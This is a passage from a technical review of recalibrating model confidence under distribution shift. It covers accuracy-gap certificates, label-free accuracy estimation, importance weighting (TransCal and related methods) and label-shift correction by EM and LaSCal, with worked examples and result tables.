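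Automatic rules graded each answer as correct or incorrect, for example by matching numbers or running tests on code. For summaries and misconceptions, the rules measured word overlap with a reference, and a small language model judged borderline cases. The labels in these two domains are less reliable, but the main correlation was similar without them.

The researchers split each domain's questions into a set of 24 and a set of 16. In the source domain, they used the 24 to fit the correction and the 16 to estimate accuracy. In the target domain, they used the 16 to estimate accuracy and the 24 to test the correction. No label therefore counted towards both the gap and the test result.

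For the first eight judges, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25. Larger gaps went with smaller improvements or more harm, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.55. If the gap and the test result had been computed from the same labels, the correlation would have appeared to be 0.44. On the second model's answers, the correlation was only 0.09, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.34.

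Sampling noise probably explains part of this weakness. With 16 labels from each domain, the standard error of the gap can be almost 18 points. But an engineer with equally few labels would face the same noise. The same 16 target labels also gave a better predictor, the uncorrected model's Brier score. In a regression that included the gap, this score was reliably associated with the corrected model's Brier score for both sets of answers.

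### A certificate that rarely rejects

Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower bound into a formal test, which rejects a correction if its calibration error on the target must be above some tolerance. The test replaces each mean in the bound with an estimate from a sample, then subtracts a margin of $4\epsilon_s+2\epsilon_t$ for sampling error. For a domain with $n$ labels,

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}},$$

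where $K$ is the number of corrections under test and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that any of the bounds is wrong. With six corrections, $\delta=0.05$ and equal numbers of labels from the source and the target, the margins are as follows.

| Labels per domain | $\epsilon$ | Margin subtracted | Share of bad corrections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0 |
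| 512 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The last column shows the test's power. A bad correction here is one with a true calibration error above 0.10. The first row comes from the real audit, where the test rejected nothing. The other rows come from simulated populations with known true error, based on the audit's records.

An accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, so with 16 labels the margin is larger than any possible gap. With 1,024 labels, proving an error above 0.10 still requires a gap of more than 0.43, such as a fall in accuracy from 90% to below 47%, even if the mean score has not changed. Few transfers were that extreme, so the test's power was only 0.13. The bounds were never wrong in the simulations, but a correction that passes the test may still be bad.

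Some of this weakness comes from using the accuracy gap. Using the target labels to compare $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$ directly needs a margin of only $2\epsilon_t$, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels. This comparison would still miss the target with reversed scores, where both means are 1/2. Afrin and Shihab found that 16 target labels were more useful for fitting a new temperature than for running the test.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

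Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on the target without labels. The simplest uses the model's average confidence on the target, which assumes that confidence and accuracy match on average. Another, difference of confidences, takes the model's accuracy on the source and subtracts any drop in average confidence from source to target. It assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount on both distributions.

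Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the model's source accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of source inputs, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of them exceed. If only 75% of target inputs exceed it, the estimated target accuracy is 75%. This assumes that the same threshold would match accuracy on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for a simple linear classifier when the shift changes only how often a misleading feature agrees with the label. In the same setting, other changes to the inputs make ATC overestimate accuracy.

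None of these methods can detect a fall in accuracy that leaves the scores unchanged.

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data with different random choices and estimate the error rate as the share of target inputs on which they disagree. This works if the networks' combined predictions are calibrated on the target, but it underestimates the error if both networks tend to make the same mistakes. Garg and colleagues compared the methods after temperature scaling on the source. The figures are average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

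| Target | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, new subgroups within each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups within each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was still off by 11 to 18 points when the classes contained kinds of animal or object absent from training.

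### Bounding the error instead

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used disagreement to find an upper bound on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. The bound is

$$\text{target error}\le\text{source error}+(d_t-d_s)+\text{sampling margin},$$

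where $d_t$ and $d_s$ are the rates of disagreement between the model and the critic on the target and the source. If the model has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs, the bound is 42% plus the margin. The assumption is that the true labels do not increase the model's error by more than the critic's labels would. The critic is a simple linear classifier built on the model's own outputs or features, so this can fail if the true labels follow a more complex pattern.

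Across 11 image datasets, the bound held for 99% of shifts when the models had ordinary training or certain kinds of adaptation to the target. For the same models, ATC avoided overestimating accuracy in only 30% of cases, and average confidence in 12%. An estimator with no bias towards optimism should avoid it in about half. The bound's average error was larger, at 15.0 points against 6.7 for ATC. The bound held in only 75% of cases for models trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart, because this training makes it harder for the critic to disagree with the model only on the target.

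In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how the critic is trained. With more than two classes, the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg used can favour a critic that disagrees less than it could, which makes the bound too low. A corrected loss found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than it should have when the permitted failure rate was small. *ODD* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, a bound that is too loose, by limiting the critic's disagreement where the source and target overlap.

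### Newer tests and outside evidence

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested confidence-based performance estimates in 6,572 settings, including skin-lesion photographs from different hospitals and scans from different machines. They fitted a separate threshold or temperature for each predicted class, because models trained on classes of unequal size tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across 197 shifts in classification tasks, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points.

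Fitting by class also helped when class frequencies changed drastically. On a test set containing only the two rarest training classes, it reduced the average error of the estimates by a similar proportion, from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large. Li and colleagues call the transfer of a source-fitted correction "an assumption, not a guarantee", and recommend checking it with a small labelled target sample when the shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness.

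Most of these methods rely entirely on the model under evaluation, and the shift may bias that model's outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a general-purpose foundation model as an outside reference. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the errors of four text classifiers across 15 domains. The resulting domain rankings followed true accuracy more closely than rankings based on how far the data had shifted. The error-based rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones. Checking that match requires labels, and even a correct ranking does not give the accuracy needed to set a temperature.

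## Reweighting source data when the inputs have changed

Under covariate shift, the labelled source data still shows how often the model is right on each kind of input, but the proportions of each kind are wrong. Importance weighting corrects them by counting each source example $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ times, where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target input densities. The engineer then fits the temperature, or any other correction, to the weighted examples.

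### Why weighted source loss equals target loss

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss of the corrected model on input $x$ with label $y$, such as the log loss at some temperature. Its average on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]=\sum_x q(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)].$$

(For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums over $x$.) The derivation requires the probability of each label given the input to be the same on the source and the target, because the source labels stand in for the missing target labels. It also requires the source to have data wherever the target does, because $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined where $p(x)=0$.

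Afrin and Shihab prove the identity for corrections of a judge's score and add the condition that the score must be a fixed function of the input. If a judge samples its replies at random, the random seed counts as part of the input.

The identity holds at every temperature, so the temperature with the lowest weighted source loss also has the lowest target loss.

### Easy and hard inputs

Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones. Easy inputs make up 90% of the source data but only 30% of the target data. The calculation below uses 1,000 source labels.

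| Inputs | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Source labels | Right | Weighted labels | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 900 | 855 | 300 | 285 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 | 100 | 60 | 700 | 420 |

The accuracy is 0.915 without weights and 705/1,000, or 0.705, with them. The weighted figure equals the model's true accuracy on the target (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60). If every prediction has a logit of 4, weighting raises the fitted temperature from 1.68 to 4.59 and lowers the confidence from 0.915 to 0.705. This confidence is right on average, but still too low for the easy inputs and too high for the hard ones.

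The correction has a cost. The 100 hard examples now carry 70% of the weight, so the result depends mostly on them. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times(1/3)^2+100\times 7^2}=200.$$

Reweighting raises the standard error of the estimated accuracy from 0.9 percentage points to a little over 3. About 200 labels from the target would give similar precision to the 1,000 reweighted source labels, and using them wouldn't require either assumption.

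The effective sample size falls quickly as overlap shrinks. If only 1% of the source were hard, each hard example would have a weight of 70, and the same 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of about 20. If the source had no hard inputs at all, the weighted data would contain only easy ones, and the estimated target accuracy would be 0.95. The effective sample size would then be 1,000, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

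### Estimating the weights with a classifier

For images and text, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are unknown. Engineers usually estimate their ratio with a domain classifier, which predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. Training it takes only unlabelled inputs. Let $d(x)$ be its probability that $x$ came from the target, and let $n_s$ and $n_t$ be the numbers of source and target inputs in its training data. By Bayes' rule,

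$$w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

In the example, with 1,000 inputs each from the source and the target, 700 of the 800 hard inputs come from the target. The classifier should therefore give a hard input $d=700/800=0.875$, so its weight is 0.875/0.125 = 7. An easy input should get $d=300/1{,}200=0.25$, so its weight is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

The weights then multiply each example's loss in the fit of the temperature:

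$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\sum_i w(x_i)\,\bigl[-\log \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}\bigr].$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves $\hat T$ unchanged, so only their relative sizes matter.

The weight is very sensitive to small changes in $d(x)$ when $d(x)$ is close to 1. With equal sample sizes, $d=0.99$ gives a weight of 99 and $d=0.999$ gives 999. The domain classifier must therefore be well calibrated, because an overconfident one can produce a few very large weights that dominate the fit.

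When the source and target overlap, estimated weights can work very well. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applied a controlled shift to data on robot movements and built prediction sets meant to include the true outcome 90% of the time. Under the strongest shift, sets built without weights included it only 55.0% of the time. Learned weights raised this by 35.9 points, to about 91%, and closely tracked the exact weights. The effective sample size fell as the shift grew.

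### Three methods from 2020

In 2020, three groups adapted weighting to neural network calibration. Park, Bastani and colleagues fitted a temperature with a weighted Brier score (*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). Pampari and Ermon used weighted log loss for both temperature and Platt scaling (*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*). Wang, Long and colleagues minimised a weighted ECE in their method, TransCal (*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*).

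| Method | Loss | Control of large weights | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Brier score | A limit on each weight, and training that makes source and target features alike | An upper bound on target calibration error |
| Pampari and Ermon | Log loss | Weights computed from features that differ less between domains, then normalised | Weighted loss equals target loss if the weights are exact |
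| TransCal | ECE | An exponent on the weights, and a correction for sampling variance | Bounds on the bias and variance of the estimated calibration error |

The upper bound is the most ambitious guarantee, but it is very loose because it multiplies the domain classifier's excess squared error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest weight allowed. For $U = 7$, as in the example, this factor is 4,096.

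Minimising the bound also gives a different answer from minimising the target loss, because the bound adds half of the unweighted source loss to allow for errors in the weights. Each source data point therefore has an effective weight of $w+\tfrac12$. In the example, the weights become 0.83 and 7.5, and the fitted confidence is 0.775. The model would be overconfident by 7 points on the target even if the domain classifier were perfect.

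TransCal replaces each weight $w$ with $w^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ applies the full correction, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the shift. Values in between shrink the largest weights, which reduces variance but leaves the reweighted data closer to the source distribution.

| Weights in the example | Hard weight ÷ easy weight | Fitted confidence | Effective sample size |
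|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda=0$) | 1 | 0.915 | 1,000 |
| Square root ($\lambda=0.5$) | 4.6 | 0.832 | 615 |
| $w+\tfrac12$ | 9 | 0.775 | 360 |
| Exact ($\lambda=1$) | 21 | 0.705 | 200 |

Wang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the temperature together by minimising the weighted ECE. This can't identify the right exponent in the example, because every prediction has the same logit and so some temperature brings the weighted ECE to zero for any $\lambda$. Only $\lambda=1$ leads to the correct confidence. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best exponent depends on several unknown features of the problem, including the severity of the shift, the noise and the accuracy of the estimated weights.

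TransCal's variance correction uses quantities whose averages are known in advance, such as the true weights, which average 1 over the source. If the weights in a sample average 1.2 and large weights tend to go with large errors, the method lowers its estimate of the calibration error.

### How much the 2020 methods recovered

Pampari and Ermon first tested weighting with known weights. They took two CIFAR-10 classes at a time and changed their proportions between source and target. When the ratio went from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target, weighting cut the ECE after temperature scaling from 0.124 to 0.030. A temperature fitted on target labels reached 0.027, so weighting achieved 97% of the improvement possible with target labels. The test was favourable because only the class frequencies changed and each image's weight followed from its class. When they added noise to the weights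 in a further test, the result could be worse than with no correction.

Estimated weights were much less reliable. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of object in four styles, from clipart to ordinary photographs, which gives 12 transfers from one style to another. The average ECE over these transfers was as follows.

| Correction | Fitted without weights | Fitted with weights | Fitted on target labels |
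|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

With no correction, the average was 0.103. Weighting helped temperature scaling in only 6 of the 12 transfers, but it helped Platt scaling in 11 and made no difference in the other. The multiclass version of Platt scaling has many more parameters than temperature scaling, so it may have fitted the source data more closely and therefore benefited more from weighting.

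Park and colleagues tested weighting with and without their feature training, in which a network learns features that make the source and target hard to tell apart. The figures are ECE in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Source and target | No correction | Temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with feature training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits to handwritten digits | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
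| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera photographs to Amazon product images | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone was very effective in the first row but harmful in the second, where its result also varied by about 9 points between runs. Few of the handwritten digits resembled house numbers, so the fit depended on a small number of weights that the domain classifier estimated poorly. In the third row, feature training accounted for nearly all of the improvement, bringing the ECE to 21.4% without any weighting.

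Wang and colleagues reported more consistent gains. Their oracle was a temperature fitted on target labels. The first three rows below are for the same kind of network, trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The figures are again ECE in per cent.

| Transfer | Source-fitted temperature | Park and colleagues | TransCal | Oracle | Share recovered by TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
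| Office-Home, average of 6 transfers | 17.5 | 18.0 | 11.6 | 6.1 | 52% |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 66% |
| Simulated to real images | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 60% |
| Amazon reviews, average of 12 transfers | 9.2 | – | 5.9 | 2.2 | 47% |

For networks trained in other ways, the share recovered on images ranged from 30% to 72%. On the reviews, the source-fitted temperature was worse than no correction in four of the 12 transfers, all from electronics or kitchen appliances to books or DVDs. TransCal was better than no correction in all 12.

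On another kind of network, removing the variance correction raised TransCal's average ECE on Office-Home from 13.5% to 18.6%, worse than the 16.8% from a temperature fitted to source data. TransCal also did not succeed on every dataset. It remained far from the oracle when Dong and colleagues tested it on digit images in 2026.

### Weighting the scores of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab included weighted Platt scaling in their audit of language-model judges. To check their implementation, they first constructed shifts for which they knew the exact weights.

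In the main test, answers with scores below the median had a 75% chance of being right, and answers above it had 25%. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Platt scaling could not represent accuracy falling as scores rose, because the researchers did not allow a negative slope. Without weights, it learned from the source that most answers were wrong, but most target answers were right.

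| Constructed shift | Brier score without weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift, pattern that Platt scaling can't fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift, pattern from real judges | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first row, the estimated weights did as well as the exact ones, so the implementation passed this check. The resulting probabilities were still not useful, since always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 and the true probabilities would have given about 0.19. In the second row, Platt scaling fitted the pattern well enough without weights. In the third row, the relation between scores and correctness had reversed, which no weighting of the source data can fix.

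The covariate shifts in the constructed tests changed only how common each score was, not the accuracy at a given score. The tests therefore do not cover the example with easy and hard inputs, where accuracy at the same score falls, so the weights have to depend on features of the input other than the score.

On the real transfers between domains, weighting had no effect. The Brier score was 0.362 with and without it, and the harm rate was 0.34 in both cases. The domain classifier used the words and word pairs in each question. It separated the source from the target almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random target input above a random source input. In the easy and hard example, it would be 0.80.)

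The weights were nevertheless almost equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. This was probably because the classifier recognised every source question as clearly from the source. The weights were then all similarly tiny, and became about 1 after the researchers capped the largest and rescaled the rest. A high effective sample size can therefore mean either that the domains are alike or that they have nothing in common, and the AUROC is needed to tell which.

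Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains did not overlap in this representation, but their AUROC of 1.0 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They trained the classifier on only 24 source and 16 target questions and did not use cross-fitting, which would have scored each question with a classifier trained without it. With more word features than questions, a classifier can often separate the two samples it was trained on even when they come from the same distribution. School mathematics and programming questions do use different words, but 40 questions are too few to measure how much the two domains overlap.

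### Could another representation restore overlap?

A domain classifier can separate two datasets by features that are unrelated to correctness. Suppose every source prompt begins with "Question:" and no target prompt does. The classifier can then separate the two datasets perfectly, and no source example looks like a target example. If the engineer removes this prefix and describes each prompt only by its difficulty, the weights are 1/3 and 7 again.

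*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifier training with importance weights computed from a representation $R(x)$, a shorter description of the input that a network learns from the source labels. The weighting identity still holds if $R(x)$ keeps everything in $x$ that helps predict the label. For recalibration, the representation should also include the model's score, because the loss depends on it.

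Describing the inputs with fewer dimensions makes the weights much easier to estimate. The paper's error bounds shrink as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+k)}$, where $n$ is the sample size, $k$ the number of input dimensions and $\beta$ the smoothness of the functions to be learned. With $\beta=2$, halving the bound takes about 4,100 times as much data in 20 dimensions, but about 23 times as much in 5. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets, though Jiao and colleagues did not set out to measure calibration.

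A representation can also discard too much information. If it omits difficulty, easy and hard inputs look the same, so every weight is 1 and the model's confidence stays at 0.915 on a target where its accuracy is 0.705. The source and target appear to overlap perfectly, but the probability of being right given the representation differs between them. Training features to make the source and target indistinguishable carries this risk, because it may remove information about difficulty.

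For language models, sentence embeddings are an alternative to word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a domain classifier on embeddings of prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their weighted prediction sets included the right answer more reliably than unweighted ones. But embeddings typically have several hundred dimensions, and Lin, Li and colleagues warn that a large shift can still make the weights extremely unequal, so they limit the influence of a new prompt's weight. They tested the weights on prediction sets, and the same weights might not improve a temperature.

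Engineers can also restrict the correction to the part of the target that the source covers. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) does this without a domain classifier. It chooses weights between 0 and a fixed limit so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs as closely as possible on a large set of features. A second version also drops target inputs that have no close counterpart in the source, while keeping at least a chosen share of the target. On predictions of molecular properties, the method reduced the coverage error of prediction sets by more than half compared with earlier approaches. The second version's guarantee applies only to the inputs it keeps, so engineers need another way to handle the rest.

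These methods might find overlap between some domains in the judge audit, such as the three kinds of question answering. For school mathematics and summarisation to overlap, a representation would have to ignore the subject almost entirely and keep something like difficulty or answer length. Weighting would then assume that a judge's score is equally reliable for a hard mathematics answer and a hard summary. Testing that assumption requires labelled examples of both.

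## Correcting probabilities when class frequencies have changed

Importance weighting needs a weight for every input, and these weights are hard to estimate when the source and target data barely overlap. Under label shift, one weight per class is enough because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. An engineer can use these class weights to correct the model's probabilities without refitting anything on the source data.

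*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to sort customer messages. When the bank checked the model, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints, but neither complaints nor other messages are written any differently than before.

### Multiplying the odds

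Let $y=1$ for a complaint and $y=0$ for any other message. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a complaint on the source are

$$\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 0)}\cdot\frac{p(1)}{p(0)}.$$

The first factor on the right is how much more typical the message is of complaints than of other messages. Label shift leaves this factor alone and changes only the second, from $p(1)/p(0)$ to $q(1)/q(0)$. The target odds are therefore

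$$\frac{q(1\mid x)}{q(0\mid x)}=\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}\times\frac{q(1)/q(0)}{p(1)/p(0)}.$$

For the bank, the multiplier is $(0.4/0.6)/(0.1/0.9)=6$. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

| Source score | Source odds | Target odds | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
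| 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 54 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the odds by 6 adds $\log 6\approx 1.79$ to every logit. Platt scaling can make this change through its intercept, but temperature scaling can't because it has no intercept.

With several classes, let $w_k=q(k)/p(k)$ be the ratio of the new to the old frequency of class $k$. The corrected probability is

$$q(k\mid x)=\frac{w_k\,p(k\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(j\mid x)}.$$

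Engineers can also use these weights to retrain the classifier, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, but correcting the probabilities takes much less computation.

Even the best possible source classifier needs this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which two classes go from 50% each to 20% and 80%. The correction multiplies the odds of the second class by 4, so a source probability of 0.50 for that class should become 0.80. In the paper's simulation, recalibrating with estimated weights gave almost the same result as recalibrating with the true weights.

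### Inverting the confusion matrix

The bank does not know that complaints have risen to 40%, so it has to estimate the new proportion from unlabelled messages. Suppose its model flags 90% of complaints and 10% of other messages.

| 1,000 messages | Complaints flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Complaints among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 180 | 50% |
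| Target | 360 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 420 | 86% |

The model gives flagged messages a score of 0.50 and the rest a score of 0.012 (10 complaints among 820 messages), so it is calibrated on the source data.

A confusion matrix records how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. Lipton and colleagues used it to estimate label shift. The bank measures the two flag rates, 0.90 and 0.10, on labelled source messages, and the total share flagged, 0.42, on unlabelled target messages. If $\pi$ is the new share of complaints, then

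$$0.90\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi)=0.42,$$

which gives $\pi=0.40$. For any number of classes, the same calculation is

$$\hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu,$$

where $\hat C_{ij}$ is the share of source examples with prediction $i$ and true class $j$, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the share of target examples with prediction $i$. In the example, the weights are 4 for complaints and 2/3 for other messages.

This works only if the model's predictions differ between classes. Solving for $\pi$ here means dividing by the difference in flag rates, 0.80. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the bank would divide by 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would become an error of ten percentage points in the estimate of $\pi$. Sampling noise can also make a weight negative, and Lipton and colleagues set such weights to zero. A later variant, regularised learning under label shift (RLLS), penalises weights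 more the further they are from 1.

### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between correcting the scores and re-estimating the frequencies. Saerens and colleagues proposed it for this problem in 2002. The bank starts with the old frequency of complaints, 10%, and repeats two steps:

- Correct every target score with the odds formula, using the current estimate of the frequency.
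- Average the corrected scores, and take the result as the new estimate.

| Round | Frequency used | Flagged messages | Other messages | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.714 | 0.030 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.807 | 0.049 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.839 | 0.061 | 0.388 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.857 | 0.069 | 0.400 |

The estimated frequency stops changing at 40%, where the average of the corrected scores equals the frequency used to correct them. The bank then has both the new frequency and the corrected scores.

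EM maximises the likelihood of the unlabelled target data, which, apart from a constant, is

$$\sum_i\log\sum_k \frac{q(k)}{p(k)}\,p(k\mid x_i).$$

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that this function is concave in the new frequencies, so EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum worse than the global one.

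### Why EM needs a calibrated model

The confusion matrix depends only on which messages the model flags, but EM also depends on the scores. Suppose the model flags the same messages but gives them a score of 0.80 instead of 0.50. The confusion matrix still gives a complaint rate of 40%, while EM gives 46%. EM then raises the score of flagged messages to 0.97, although only 86% of them are complaints. Even on source data, where the complaint rate is still 10%, EM would estimate it as 18%.

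Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, derive the size of this error in a simple case. The source has two equally common classes, and a classifier is right with probability $a$ on each but always states confidence $c$. If one class has share $\alpha$ on the target, the error in EM's estimate of that share is

$$\left|\frac{(1-2\alpha)(a-c)}{2c-1}\right|.$$

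The error is proportional to both the shift and the miscalibration. For example, EM estimates a class's share at 72.5% when its true share is 80%, the classifier's accuracy is 0.80 and its confidence is 0.90.

Garg and colleagues also prove that EM converges to the true weights if the model is fully calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. It is not enough for each class's probability to be calibrated separately.

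Their analysis also explains why EM can be more accurate than the confusion-matrix method once the model is calibrated. Using the confusion matrix is roughly equivalent to running EM after a very coarse calibration that treats all examples with the same predicted class alike, so it ignores whether a prediction was made with confidence 0.55 or 0.99. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was between a tenth and a half of the confusion-matrix method's, depending on the shift.

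### What class-specific bias terms add

Temperature scaling often isn't enough to prepare a model for EM. A single temperature can leave the average probability of one class too high and that of another too low, and EM mistakes such differences for changes in class frequency. Alexandari and colleagues add a bias term $b_k$ for each class:

$$p_k=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T+b)_k.$$

With two classes, this is equivalent to Platt scaling. The engineer fits $T$ and the bias terms by minimising log loss on labelled source data. Setting the derivative with respect to $b_k$ to zero gives

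$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_k(x_i)=\frac{n_k}{n},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples of class $k$. The average probability of each class therefore equals its frequency in the fitting data, which is the property that temperature scaling lacks.

Alexandari and colleagues also changed EM's starting point. They prove that when class frequencies have not shifted, EM stays at the source frequencies only if these are estimated by averaging the model's predictions on the source data. They therefore start from these averages instead of the label frequencies. The two match after bias correction. Without that correction, starting from the label frequencies gave poor results and sometimes made the predictions worse than no adaptation.

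The combination was tested on simulated shifts. The figures are median squared errors in the estimated class weights for the largest samples tested. The last column gives the errors for RLLS using the model's bias-corrected probabilities.

| Data and shift | EM, no calibration | EM, temperature only | EM, temperature and bias | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong shift | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
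| CIFAR-100, strong shift | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Retinal photographs, healthy share up from 73% to 90% | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Temperature scaling alone barely helped in the first and third rows, while the bias terms reduced the error by about 97% and 80%. EM was not always better than RLLS, which had the lower error on CIFAR-100 with a mild shift (0.073 against 0.088).

One model can estimate the class frequencies while another makes the predictions. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) train a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the class proportions in a stream of unlabelled data, and use the estimates to adapt the original model.

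### LaSCal: estimating calibration error without target labels

The class weights can also show how miscalibrated a model is on the target. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate this error and choose the temperature that minimises it. Their method sorts the probabilities for each class into bins. For class $k$ and bin $b$, Bayes' rule gives the estimated frequency of the class among target examples in the bin:

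$$\hat P_t(k\mid b)=\frac{\hat w_k\,n_{k,b}/n}{m_b/m}.$$

Here $n_{k,b}$ is the number of source examples of class $k$ in the bin, out of $n$ source examples, and $m_b$ is the number of target examples in the bin, out of $m$. In the bank's case, 90 of 1,000 source messages were flagged complaints, the weight for complaints is 4, and 420 of 1,000 target messages are flagged. The estimate is $4\times 0.09/0.42=0.857$, which is the true rate.

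LaSCal estimates the error by averaging the squared gap between these frequencies and the model's probabilities over all target examples and classes. It then searches for the $T$ that minimizes this estimate. The search uses no target labels, but it needs labelled source data for $n_{k,b}$ and the weights.

The published tests compared the method with corrections fitted to source data and with TransCal, the weighting method for covariate shift. Classes were equally frequent in the target data but not in the source data. The figures are calibration errors summed over classes, multiplied by 100, and averaged over four networks per dataset.

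| Dataset | No correction | Source temperature | TransCal | EM with bias terms | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 56.4 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam, photographs from animal traps | 19.4 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

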